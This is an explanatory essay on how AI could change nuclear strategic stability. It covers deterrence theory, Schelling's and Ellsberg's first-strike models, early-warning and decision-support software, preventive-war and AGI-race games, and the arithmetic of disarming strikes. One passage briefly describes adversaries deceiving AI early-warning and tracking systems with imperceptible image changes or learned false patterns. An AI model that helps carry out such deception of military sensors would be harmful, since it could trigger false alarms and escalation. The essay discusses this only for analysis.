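# How artificial intelligence could change strategic stability, and what illustrative scenarios can show about it

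## What strategic stability is and where AI touches it

Strategic stability is a relation between armed rivals in which neither feels pressure to start or escalate a war it would not otherwise choose. The idea comes from American nuclear strategists of the late 1950s, when the United States and the Soviet Union were each acquiring weapons that could destroy the other's weapons on the ground. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) explains that stable rivals can still fight, because one of them may decide that its core interests leave it no other course. Stability removes only the pressure to start a war out of fear of the other side when both would rather avoid one. A growing number of studies examine whether artificial intelligence (AI) will add to that pressure or relieve it.

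Analysts usually divide strategic stability into crisis stability, which concerns the pressure to strike first once a crisis has begun, and arms race stability, which is the absence of strong incentives to build up forces in answer to a rival's. In Colby and Gerson's essay collection *Strategic Stability* (2013), the nuclear policy analyst James Acton treats them as one problem on different timescales. A state that fears a disarming attack can fire its weapons within minutes, put them on alert within hours, or build more of them over years.

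### Why a nuclear arsenal may fail to deter

A country deters a nuclear attack with the weapons it would have left afterwards. Analysts now call the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack a second-strike capability. *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) challenged a common view of the 1950s, that two nuclear-armed powers would deter each other automatically. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that a Russian attack would be madness even if the Russians had ten thousand warheads and the Americans had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter answered that the ten bombers would not survive to retaliate. Even if the Americans spread them over ten sites and sheltered them heavily, he put a bomber's chance of surviving the attack at about one in a million.

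Wohlstetter listed six hurdles, all of which such a force must clear. It must run safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the defences, and destroy targets that the enemy may have sheltered or evacuated.

Counterforce means attacking an opponent's nuclear weapons and their command system rather than its cities. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a weapon accurate enough for counterforce gives its owner a reason to strike first, while a weapon that can only kill people does not. He therefore found it reassuring for both sides to have missile submarines.

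Missile numbers can also be a misleading guide to stability, because a build-up on both sides can make a crisis safer. Suppose that each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one missile on the ground, and that the defender needs 100 survivors for an adequate retaliation. Schelling calculated that the attacker would need a little over 200 missiles to prevent that retaliation if the defender had 200, more than 800 if it had 400, and more than 2,400 if it had 800. He thought the model too specialised, however, to make a strong case for arms races.

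### A worked example

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether fear alone could drive two rational powers to war. His picture was a householder with a gun who meets an armed burglar at night. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. The version in his book gives each side these payoffs, here from the point of view of state A:

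| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 1 | −0.5 |
| A strikes | 0.5 | 0 |

Peace is the best outcome for both, so neither has a basic reason to attack. Now let *p* be the probability, in A's eyes, that B will strike anyway. Schelling left the cause open: B may be irrational, A may have misjudged what B wants, or somebody may send off the force by mistake. A's expected payoffs are then:

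- from waiting: (1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (−0.5) = 1 − 1.5*p*
- from striking: (1 − *p*) × 0.5 + *p* × 0 = 0.5 − 0.5*p*

At *p* = 0.2, waiting gives A 0.7 and striking gives 0.4, so A waits. At *p* = 0.6, waiting gives 0.1 and striking gives 0.2, so A strikes. The two options are equal at *p* = 0.5. B can make the same calculation. Once B sees that A will strike, B is better off striking too, and each ends with 0 when each could have had 1.

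Schelling wanted to know whether each side's fear would feed the other's and compound by degrees. In this model, the extra fear changes nothing below the threshold, and above it both sides attack for certain, so fear does not compound gradually. One dangerous-looking state is enough to make both attack. For example, both strike when one side has a 0.8 chance of attacking irrationally and the other has only a 0.2 chance.

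Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, gave the threshold a name. The "critical risk" of Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, is how likely an enemy strike must seem before striking first looks better than waiting. Write *W* for the value of no war, *F* for striking an opponent who waits, *S* for waiting and being struck, and *B* for both striking. Then

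critical risk = (*W* − *F*) / [(*W* − *F*) + (*B* − *S*)]

The table below keeps *W* at 1 and varies how much the first blow achieves. The middle row uses Schelling's numbers, and the other rows are variations on them.

| Forces on both sides | *F* | *S* | *B* | Critical risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very vulnerable | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Partly vulnerable (Schelling) | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
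| Secure second strike | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the bottom row, the victim retaliates in full whoever begins, so even a state certain of an attack would gain nothing by striking first. In the top row, a one-in-ten suspicion of attack is enough to favor striking first. Ellsberg warned that when the critical risk is low, a strike could look rational in response to the kind of ambiguous signal that every warning system occasionally produces.

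He applied the scheme to a real proposal to place slow, unprotected American missiles in Europe. They would add little to retaliation, since a surprise attack would destroy them, but a good deal to an American first strike. Both sides would therefore have less reason to wait, the Soviets because they would have more to fear from an American attack and the Americans because they would gain more by striking first. The same test applies to any new military technology, including AI, and it measures how much of the technology's value survives if the other side moves first.

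The model accounts for the weapons but leaves out emotion, bad advice and misperception, an objection Acton raises to such calculations in Colby and Gerson. He also thinks a frightened government is more likely to fire a few nuclear weapons to scare its opponent into backing down than to attempt a full disarming strike.

### Warning, command and unwanted escalation

Missiles that survive an attack can't be used without orders. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, links, procedures and people through which nuclear forces receive warnings and orders. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025), a survey by a retired US Air Force general, counts over 100 separate NC3 systems in the Air Force alone. Many additional conventional sensors and networks feed into these systems or could.

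A government that doubts whether its missiles would survive an attack can adopt launch on warning, a posture in which it may order retaliation after detecting an attack but before the attack lands. That can leave leaders a few minutes to decide. Admiral Arleigh Burke, who headed the US Navy in the late 1950s, described the dilemma in a memo that Michael Gerson quotes in Colby and Gerson. Leaders who wait may lose the missiles, but if they launch on false information, they start the war themselves. Burke was promoting missile submarines, but his reasoning holds regardless of that interest. A force that the enemy cannot find gives its owner time to check whether a warning is real.

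*Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of unintended escalation. Inadvertent escalation results from a deliberate act that the actor did not expect to cross the opponent's threshold. Accidental escalation results from something nobody in authority intended, such as a malfunction.

An example from April 1958, also in Gerson's chapter, involves both. Protesting flights by nuclear-armed American bombers over the Arctic, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, said that meteors and electronic disturbances cause images on Soviet radars too. If Soviet bombers took off in response to one, he said, the two air fleets would sight each other over the ice and each would conclude that the other was attacking. The radar image is a malfunction, but the take-off is a deliberate precaution that the other side misreads. Better radar would fix only the malfunction, which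 is why Zatsepina worries about AI systems that work exactly as intended.

### Conventional forces and the nuclear threshold

The same reasoning applies to conventional forces. If the side that strikes first can wreck the other's airfields, ships or satellites, waiting is dangerous, and two states can end up in a conventional war that neither wanted.

A stable nuclear balance can make smaller wars between nuclear powers more likely, because each side trusts the other not to use nuclear weapons over a limited fight. The political scientist Glenn Snyder described this effect in the 1960s, and scholars now call it the stability-instability paradox. In his foreword to Colby and Gerson, Schelling recalls that some analysts of the period feared "too much stability", which might have let the Soviet Union attack Western Europe without a nuclear response.

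*Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the introduction to a 2026 journal roundtable, offers the war in Ukraine as a possible case. Russia invaded, Western states armed Ukraine, and each side did the other serious harm without using nuclear weapons. The case is imperfect because fear of escalation also restrained the conventional conflict. Russian nuclear threats made Washington more careful about which weapons it sent.

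Wohlstetter had already warned against treating the levels as separate, because any limited war between major powers raises the chance of a general one. Schelling thought this risk was why a limited war could frighten an opponent. He compared the brink of war to a slope that grows steeper, where a person may slip despite his best efforts.

Shared equipment links conventional and nuclear conflict. Some missiles can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads, some satellites watch for both kinds of attack, and some communication networks serve both kinds of force. A commander who strikes such a satellite to blind the enemy's conventional forces may appear to be preparing a nuclear first strike. Specialists call this mixing entanglement, and it can easily lead to inadvertent escalation.

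### The kinds of AI at issue

"AI" covers several technologies here, and they touch stability at different points:

- pattern recognition in sensors, which picks out launchers, submarines or incoming missiles from images, radar and sonar;
- autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each one;
- decision-support systems built on language models, which assess a situation or recommend actions while a person keeps the decision;
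- agents able to attack computer networks, which carry out an intrusion with little or no human help.

In the worked example, AI can change the payoffs or *p*. Sensors that reliably found submarines would raise the value of striking first, and an AI agent that cut a rival's leaders off from their forces could do the same. A false alarm, or a mistaken assessment from a decision-support system, would raise *p*. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, makes such errors harder to catch. Each technology could also have the opposite effect, for instance by exposing a false alarm.

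AI could have these effects without having the authority to launch weapons. In September 2025, Shanahan found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), but he considered it all but certain that AI would enter neighbouring systems. The boundary between those systems and NC3 is already hard to draw. In March 2025, the head of US Strategic Command, General Anthony Cotton, told a Senate subcommittee that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making", with humans keeping the authority.

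### Disagreement over the word

People who praise or condemn a weapon for its effect on stability may mean different things by the word. Edward Warner, an American arms control negotiator cited by Acton in Colby and Gerson, distinguished three meanings. In the narrowest, stability is the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first or to build up a nuclear force. In a broader sense, it is the absence of armed conflict between nuclear powers, and in the broadest, it is peaceful relations across a region or the world. PIR Center's *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025) uses the narrow sense as its baseline and notes that this definition closely follows a joint Soviet-American statement on arms talks.

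Governments use the term "strategic stability" less consistently. In 2013 Acton found that American officials mostly used the narrow sense, while Russian officials extended it to cover the balance of conventional forces. Many Chinese writers doubted that the term applied to China and the United States, given how unequal the two were. The meaning of "deterrence" also varies. Russian doctrine, as Zatsepina describes it, treats deterrence as a continuous activity in peace and war that combines military and non-military pressure, which is much broader than the threat to retaliate.

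States can therefore judge the same development in opposite ways. In a May 2025 joint statement on strategic stability, reproduced in the Conference on Disarmament's *Note Verbale dated 15 May 2025* (2025), China and Russia called the planned American missile shield "deeply destabilizing", since a state that has struck first could use it to stop the weakened retaliation. Washington presents the shield as protection against missiles. Yet in the 1960s an American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, persuaded Soviet leaders that missile defences are closely linked to pre-emptive attack. China and Russia also condemned America's nuclear guarantees to its allies as a provocation. Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, counts those guarantees among the American aims that were hard to reconcile with mutual vulnerability. One purpose of the guarantees was to keep more countries from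 building nuclear weapons.

Gavin finds the same tension in Schelling's own work. While Schelling was writing about how to calm the nuclear balance, he advised President Kennedy in 1961 that any use of nuclear weapons in a conflict over Berlin should aim to raise the risk to the Soviet Union and signal resolve. The theory also rested on American analysts' assumption that Soviet leaders would reason about vulnerable forces as the analysts themselves did. Gerson points out that they had little, if any, evidence for this.

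### What there is to go on

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and no two nuclear powers have fought a full-scale war. Horowitz concludes that the evidence for an empirical assessment of AI's effect does not yet exist. The absence of nuclear war is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent in every year since 1945, the world would still have had about a 44 per cent chance of reaching 2026 without one. Governments may also have kept other close calls secret, which weakens the evidence further.

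The remaining evidence is indirect: theory, calculations about weapons, records of past false alarms, games, experiments and expert judgement. The main doubt about the games and experiments is how far their results hold in the real situations they represent (their external validity), because a student or officer who "launches" in a game kills nobody.

Much writing on AI and war also consists of stories about the future, which readers easily mistake for predictions. A forecast gives the probability of a defined event by a defined date, such as a 2 per cent chance that some state will use a nuclear weapon in war before 2035. Anyone can check the outcome in 2035 and, over many such forecasts, score the forecaster. An illustrative scenario is a story constructed to show how something could happen, with no claim about how likely it is. Gromyko's account of bombers over the Arctic is an example.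 No such encounter started a war, but that does not refute him, because he described how a war could start without saying how likely it was.

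## Arguments from deterrence theory: why the same capability can push either way

Deterrence theorists predict what leaders would do from what those leaders want, know and fear. This method produces plausible arguments that AI could strengthen strategic stability and plausible arguments that AI could weaken it, many of which Horowitz collects. Each argument rests on a few premises, and analysts who reach opposite conclusions often disagree about only one of them.

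### Four capabilities, argued both ways

Software that recognises a missile launch sooner gives leaders more time to decide before the missile lands. Horowitz suggests that they would then think more deliberately and feel less pressure to answer a false warning with a hasty strike. This works only if the warning is reliable and leaders spend the extra minutes checking it, and both conditions are doubtful. Developers have no large collection of real nuclear attacks to train the software on, so they must use simulated ones, and a government that trusts the result may employ fewer officers to question it. Leaders may also not use the extra minutes for checking. In *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (June 2025), SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, warns that AI tools could push officials towards faster reactions and so towards miscalculation.

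How much harm or good warning software could do depends on a country's nuclear posture. According to SIPRI, Russia and the United States keep missiles ready to launch within minutes of a warning. France has no launch-on-warning posture, while China and India typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime. Warning software could therefore do the most harm in Russia and the United States, but also the most good, because a government that might launch on warning most needs extra minutes.

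Speed raises a different problem in conventional war, where militaries want AI partly so that they can act before an opponent responds. A government might fear losing such a war before it could make a reasoned choice about nuclear weapons, and so adopt launch on warning or authorise commanders in advance to fire. The counter-argument is that nuclear war plans already account for conventional defeat, and that a country that quickly loses its army still has its missiles. This holds only if the fighting spares the nuclear forces and their command links, and Horowitz concedes that the argument is weaker where conventional and nuclear forces share a command system.

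The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI will make conquest quicker. In his chapter in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he points out that attackers have to cross open ground, where better surveillance and targeting expose them. He also thinks AI-driven hacking could discourage attacks, because a commander who suspects an enemy has broken into his networks has reason not to begin a complicated operation. But if only one side could hack this way, that side might find it easier to attack.

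Uncrewed nuclear platforms could make retaliation more certain. A submarine without a crew might stay at sea for years, and a bomber that refuelled in the air might fly for weeks. This endurance would help a country with few weapons and vulnerable bases. But these platforms would have nobody on board to notice that something is wrong. General Robin Rand, who ran the US Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, said in 2016 that he wanted a crew in the new B-21 bomber, particularly for nuclear missions.

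Russia's Poseidon is an underwater drone designed to carry a nuclear warhead. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) suggests that the Russians probably conceived it as a last resort for getting a retaliatory strike through American defences, but that Western observers saw a doomsday weapon. So a weapon can make its owner more secure and still alarm a rival.

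Outsiders could also try to deceive automated systems. Horowitz notes that third parties, as well as adversaries, might feed false signals to an AI early-warning system. A group that wanted two nuclear powers to fight could try to fake an attack. Geist and Lohn explain that a deceiver may not need access to the system. Researchers have made image-recognition programs misclassify pictures by making changes too small for a person to see. An opponent could also behave misleadingly for long enough that the system learns a false pattern.

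Deception can still be stabilising, depending on which system it targets. A country that can fool an enemy's tracking software regains confidence that its missiles would survive an attack, but a country that believes it can hide a first strike from the enemy's warning software has a new reason to attack.

### Capabilities that need not work

Geist and Lohn argued early on that AI could upset the nuclear balance even if it did not work. They drew on three workshops that the RAND Corporation held in May and June 2017, where AI researchers and nuclear specialists considered the period up to 2040. They mainly concluded that AI's effect on nuclear strategy depends at least as much on what rivals believe AI can do as on what it can actually do.

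Suppose one state announces software for tracking its rival's mobile missile launchers. The rival cannot test the software, but if it thinks the software may work, it has reason to raise its alert level or to fire early in a crisis. In Schelling's burglar game, the software may raise *p*, the probability each side assigns to an attack by the other, without changing the real payoffs. Geist and Lohn suspect that a capability that almost works could be more dangerous than one that does, because it adds to this uncertainty.

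They cite missile defence as a precedent because it fuelled arms competition even where it was not viable. They also point to Russia, where such fears about mobile missiles led the government to reinvest in large missiles in fixed silos. These would be unlikely to survive an attack without a defensive system around them, so a government that depends on them has a strong incentive to launch them early.

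The workshop participants fell into three camps. "Complacents" thought the destabilising tasks too hard even for advanced AI. "Alarmists" thought AI might upset the balance merely by seeming effective, and many would have kept it away from nuclear decisions altogether. "Subversionists" expected opponents to find ways to trick it. All agreed that the riskiest time is just after AI makes a new capability possible, when errors and misunderstandings are most likely. Geist and Lohn acknowledge that the Complacents may have been underrepresented, because the AI engineers who came were probably more interested in safety than most of their colleagues. The workshops are good evidence of which arguments specialists found credible in 2017, but they cannot show how often governments would misjudge a rival's AI.

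Geist and Lohn also describe how AI could start a virtuous circle. If better intelligence made surprise attacks harder to prepare, the United States might reassure its allies with fewer nuclear weapons, and the smaller American arsenal would reassure its rivals. The circle works only if all sides have similar intelligence, their intentions are benign and their trust in the system is justified. One of the more radical ideas was that a government could share with its adversary the algorithm that advises it on escalation. That could remove a source of misunderstanding, but it would also show the adversary exactly how far it could go before the algorithm advised escalating.

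### AI outside the nuclear forces

SIPRI argues that a government's use of AI could make nuclear war more likely even if it kept AI out of its nuclear forces entirely. Decision-support systems are one way this could happen. Even software that only describes a situation can influence a commander through what it displays and how it words its output. Predictive software does well with physical questions, such as where a ballistic missile will land, but less well with intentions, which a government must judge when deciding whether an opponent is sending a signal or preparing to attack. A person with full authority over the final decision may therefore still be working from a distorted picture.

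AI can also help conventional weapons find and hit missile launchers or command posts, which may threaten an opponent's nuclear forces whether or not the attacker intends it. SIPRI says AI could worsen the dangers of entanglement, for instance through a cyberattack on a satellite that serves both nuclear and conventional forces. It expects the pressure to be greatest on countries with smaller and less varied arsenals, such as India, North Korea and Pakistan.

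SIPRI identifies ways AI could raise the risk but does not estimate by how much. The same tools could also lower it, since software that correctly identified the attack on the satellite as part of a conventional campaign might prevent a nuclear response. Even so, the argument shows a gap in several nuclear states' promises to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, because those promises do not cover AI in conventional military systems.

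### Overconfidence, distrust and calibration

Horowitz tries to reconcile the optimists and the pessimists by suggesting that each may be right at a different time. His model compares how effective people think a particular use of AI is with how effective it really is. It has three stages:

1. In the overconfidence stage, people expect too much. This does little harm if a military never fields the technology. If it does, operators may accept the machine's mistakes, and leaders who believe that AI surveillance gives them an edge may take more chances in a crisis. Horowitz considers this the most dangerous stage.
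2. In the trust-gap stage, expectations have fallen, perhaps after accidents, while the technology has kept improving. Militaries now neglect tools that would help them, such as software that could expose a false alarm. Horowitz compares this to the American Civil War, when leading Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles although breech-loading and repeating rifles were already mature.
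3. In the calibration stage, knowledge and experience bring expectations into line with performance, and both kinds of mistake become less likely.

Horowitz does not claim that every technology follows this path. DVD players, for example, improved steadily without a period of hype. An early accident can also turn a whole bureaucracy against a technology. He adds that a little distrust may be useful in missile warning, even when the software is good, because it guards against automation bias.

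The third stage may be hard to reach in nuclear matters. People learn a navigation app's limits because it sometimes sends them the wrong way, but a missile-warning system might run for decades without a real attack. Its operators could learn how often it raises false alarms but not how often it would miss an attack, and each major software update would make their experience a less reliable guide. Training can narrow the gap, as Horowitz recommends, but the same lack of real cases limits exercises.

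He also argues that the danger depends on the pace of progress. If AI advances slowly, militaries will not deploy unproven software, and if it advances quickly, developers may fix the faults before they cause an accident. The danger is greatest at a pace in between, when militaries are enthusiastic enough to deploy software that is still unreliable.

To show how widely experts disagree about the pace of AI progress, Horowitz cites a 2017 survey in which the average AI researcher expected AI to be capable of mathematical research in about 45 years. AI systems already produce original mathematics, well ahead of that estimate. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, who gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. They add that many people now expect this within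 a decade.

The outdated survey matters because Horowitz's reassurance depends partly on how fast technology advances. He doubts that AI surveillance will expose hidden nuclear forces soon, but accepts that the risk would grow if AI and related technologies, such as batteries and communications, advanced faster than most experts assumed. Fast progress in mathematics is only weak evidence that those related technologies will also advance quickly.

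### Do secure states take fewer risks?

Horowitz's main prediction is that the more confident a nuclear state is in its second strike, the less willing it will be to use AI in ways that sacrifice reliability for speed or endurance. A state that fears a disarming attack has more to gain from uncrewed weapons or from responding without deliberation. As support, he cites the caution of senior American officials and Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear submarines and bombers. He suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, might also find automation tempting, but calls this an empirical question.

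A secure state that handed much of its early warning to AI would count against his claim, as would a vulnerable state that had the means to automate but did not do so over many years. An analyst would have to measure each state's confidence in advance, using evidence other than its choices about AI. Otherwise anyone could call a state that took risks insecure, and the claim could never be proven wrong.

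Russia illustrates the difficulty. SIPRI expects large and varied arsenals to remain relatively secure, which suggests that Russia should be cautious. Horowitz explains Russia's behaviour by its sense that its conventional forces are inferior, which makes it rely more on nuclear weapons. Geist and Lohn point to its fear of American missile defences and counterforce weapons. Both explanations are plausible, but they depend on what Russian leaders believe, and outsiders infer much of that from Russia's actions.

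China is a poor fit for a different reason. SIPRI thinks China is probably expanding its nuclear arsenal partly because it doubts that its deterrent would survive an attack. If so, China has responded to insecurity by building more weapons. A state can also respond by hiding its weapons better, so insecurity need not lead to risky automation.

Horowitz also argues that autocrats may like automation because it reduces their dependence on soldiers who might disobey. Russia and North Korea are autocracies, so if they automate, it will be hard to tell whether fear of foreign attack or distrust of their own officers led them to. India would be a more informative case because it is a democracy and SIPRI lists it among the countries with smaller and less varied forces.

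The claim also covers only what a state does with its own arsenal, but a secure state can endanger stability by making others insecure. Geist and Lohn report that the United States was interested in tracking the mobile missiles of minor nuclear powers, and that Russia and China feared the technology would develop into a threat to them. Confidence in its own second strike gives the United States no reason to forgo such tracking.

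### The argument for preventive war

A state may also consider attacking because it expects to be weaker later. This worry is strongest with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people on most or all cognitive tasks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that if governments believe AGI will bring decisive superiority, they have an incentive to go to war to stop a rival from getting it. The incentive is greatest if the rival cannot credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate them.

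Fearon set out the general logic in a 1995 article on the causes of war. Suppose that states A and B are dividing a prize worth 1 in every period, for ever. Each values a payoff one period away at 0.9 of the same payoff today, which makes the whole stream worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. The winner of a war takes everything, and war costs each side 1. A would win today with probability 0.6. From the next period on, B's better AI reduces that to 0.5. A's options are then worth:

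- war now: 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5
- war in the next period, valued at that time: 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4
- the best peace that B can credibly offer: 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6

In the last line, B gives A the entire prize for one period. After that, B has no reason to give A more than the 4 that A could get by fighting. A therefore attacks now, even though both would do better under an agreement that gave A a share of 0.55 in every period. That agreement would be worth 5.5 to A and 4.5 to B, whereas war now gives them 5 and 3. But once B had grown stronger, it could cut A's share to 0.4, and A would gain nothing by going to war over it. A can foresee this, so it does not believe B's promise to keep the share at 0.55.

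Small changes can reverse the result. If A's chance of winning fell only to 0.55, the best credible peace would be worth 5.05 and A would wait. A would also stop preferring war now if fighting reduced each side's payoff by 5 instead of 1.

The most important thing missing from the model is nuclear retaliation. Suppose B's retaliation would do A 100 units of harm, ten times the value of the whole prize. If war carried more than a 4 per cent chance of such retaliation, the expected harm to A would rise above 5 and A would be better off waiting. In the model, B can demand more from A later because B has become more likely to win a war. But if A's own nuclear weapons can still destroy B's cities, B's stronger army does not allow it to take everything.

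Fearon, in his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, argues that getting to AGI first would bring too little military advantage over a nuclear state to justify a war. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. He thinks that even a state without AGI could protect its deterrent by using decoys, isolating command systems from outside networks or hiding weapons on an enemy's territory. The attacker could never rehearse a disarming strike, and its success would depend on thousands of uncertain steps. His argument is strongest for countries whose nuclear forces are well prepared, and it does not apply to countries without nuclear weapons.

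The model also leaves out everything between peace and all-out war. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist writing in the same volume, lists cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination among the ways to slow a rival's AI programme. These cost less than a war and are easier to deny, which makes them more tempting, but they may only delay the programme and could still escalate.

Finally, the model assumes that A knows its position will worsen. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over a rival's seemingly harmless research, and think leaders may dismiss superintelligent AI as science fiction. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that clear signs of a rival's AI rapidly improving itself might cause similar alarm.

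Whether China would feel such alarm is an open question. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, collects reasons for and against the premise that China expects an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, meaning that the Communist Party would lose control of the country or China would cease to be a great power. Mueller raises the possibility that China would rather let the Americans develop superintelligence first and then copy them, in which case attacking American laboratories would be self-defeating.

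### The argument for racing

If getting AGI first is so valuable, each side may try to get it first instead of attacking. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent the case for racing with these payoffs, A's first:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

A and B each do better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get a payoff of 2. If both had held back, each would have got 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it depends only on the ranking of the payoffs.

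Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this picture. They argue that racing makes disasters such as nuclear war or loss of control over AI more likely for everyone, that the winner may not be able to dominate the loser, and that one country's racing encourages its rival to race. Suppose that these dangers lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2.5. Each side then does best by holding back if the other holds back and racing if the other races. This is the same structure as Schelling's burglar game, so a race could start only because each side fears that the other will race.

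Analysts also disagree about whether a faster race is more dangerous. The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI, when nobody knows what rivals can do. Fast progress would shorten that period, and AGI might then help governments predict how a crisis would unfold. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, sees speed as the problem because it leads developers to cut corners. He observes that outside testers now typically get days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for many months.

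Kreps assumes that governments can observe enough of each other's progress to keep their expectations realistic. She admits that a country that is open about its AI may lose out to one that is not. A race strengthens the incentive for secrecy, so this stabilising assumption is least likely to hold when competition is fiercest.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

At least five separate unknowns lie between an AI capability and its effect on stability:

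- Technology: AI may or may not become reliable enough for a given task, and it may be held back by sensors, batteries or communications.
- Adoption: a military has to buy the system, train people to use it and decide how much authority to give it. Fearon thinks that turning AI's ideas into working forces may depend more on a country's government and society than on its AI.
- Countermeasures: opponents can hide, disperse, deceive or build more weapons. What matters is whether they do so before someone exploits their weakness.
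- Perception: leaders act on what they believe about their own systems and their rivals', and they may be wrong in either direction.
- Interaction: these effects can combine in ways that no one would expect from studying them singly. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper that draws on interviews with senior national security leaders, expect AI to affect military force, the resources behind national power and states' understanding of their surroundings. A country might protect its missiles from hackers by cutting off all communication with them after launch, as Fearon notes, but it could not then call back a missile fired in error.

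## Calculations of a disarming strike: could AI find and destroy a nuclear arsenal?

Whether AI upsets deterrence depends largely on whether an attacker could destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival fired them. Analysts can estimate this roughly from sensor physics, missile flight times and the size of the area where a weapon might be. For each hidden launcher, the attacker must complete six steps in sequence, and AI helps with some steps much more than others.

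| Step | What AI adds | What AI does not solve |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a possible launcher | Sorts through more images and signals than analysts could | A sensor has to be in range and pointing the right way |
| Identify it | Recognises shapes, signals and habits of movement | Decoys and disguises, with few wartime examples to learn from |
| Track it | Combines sensors and predicts the next move | Tunnels, gaps in coverage and attacks on satellites |
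| Pass on the position | Shortens the time between an image and an order | Missiles already in flight may be unable to receive updates |
| Strike | Matches warheads to targets quickly | Flight time and the number of warheads available |
| Confirm | Compares images from before and after | A wrecked decoy can look like a wrecked launcher |

Small losses along the chain add up. Suppose that each of the first five steps works 99 per cent of the time and that the steps fail independently. The attacker then destroys a given launcher with probability 0.99⁵, or about 0.95. Against 100 launchers, 5 survive on average, but the chance of destroying them all depends on how the failures are related:

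- If each launcher's fate is independent of the others', the chance that none survives is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6 per cent.
- If all the launchers share one fate, the chance that none survives is 95 per cent, and there is a 5 per cent chance that all 100 do.

If failures are independent, an attacker who wants a 90 per cent chance of destroying every launcher needs a success rate of about 0.999 against each one. To reach that rate, each of the five steps can fail only about once in 5,000 attempts.

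A real attack would fall between the two cases. AI probably moves it closer to the case of shared fate, because the same software would examine the images of every launcher. If a new kind of camouflage defeats that software once, it may hide the whole force.

### Silos

A missile silo stays in one place, so the attacker can skip the search. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that accurate weapons had made silos vulnerable and that better sensors were doing the same to hidden weapons. Their policy brief on the article, the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, gives a warhead from an American submarine about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance in 2017. Against 200 silos, with warheads that fail independently, those figures imply:

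| Warheads per silo | Average survivors, 1985 | Average survivors, 2017 | Chance that none survives, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | 20 | almost zero |
| 2 | 166 | 2 | 13% |
| 3 | 151 | 0.2 | 82% |

Planners used to doubt that they could send several warheads at one silo in quick succession, because the first explosion might destroy or deflect the next warhead. *Article Review 88* (Ludvik 2017), a review of an article by Lieber and Press, explains why they think this problem has gone. In their view, modern warheads sometimes break down on the way but no longer miss, so a second one can make up for a first that never arrived. Accurate weapons can also carry smaller warheads and explode high enough to cause little fallout, which could make a leader who would refuse to kill millions of civilians more willing to consider a strike.

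These gains came from missile guidance and submarine navigation rather than AI. They matter only if the missiles are still in their silos when the warheads land. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, calculate that an American president would have to order a launch at least 9 minutes before impact to save all the silo-based missiles. That would leave about 14 minutes to decide after radar confirmed a Russian attack with ordinary ballistic missiles. It would leave about 2 minutes in an attack with hypersonic gliders, which fly too low for distant radar to detect. Greater accuracy therefore gives a country with silo-based missiles more reason to launch on warning, even if the attacker could never count on hitting the missiles before they launch.

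### Mobile missiles

Russia and China put some of their missiles on large trucks. A truck that drives at 40 km/h for 20 minutes after its last sighting can be anywhere in a circle of about 560 square kilometres. The area grows with the square of the delay, so after 30 minutes it is about 1,260 square kilometres. Long-range missiles take 20 to 40 minutes to arrive, and faster image analysis cannot shorten their flight.

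An attacker could try to destroy a mobile launcher by covering the whole area where it could be with warheads. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that this would take several to a dozen warheads per launcher if the launcher had to stay on one road, and at least several dozen if it could choose between roads or drive across country. Attacking 100 launchers with 36 warheads each would take 3,600 warheads. The New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each.

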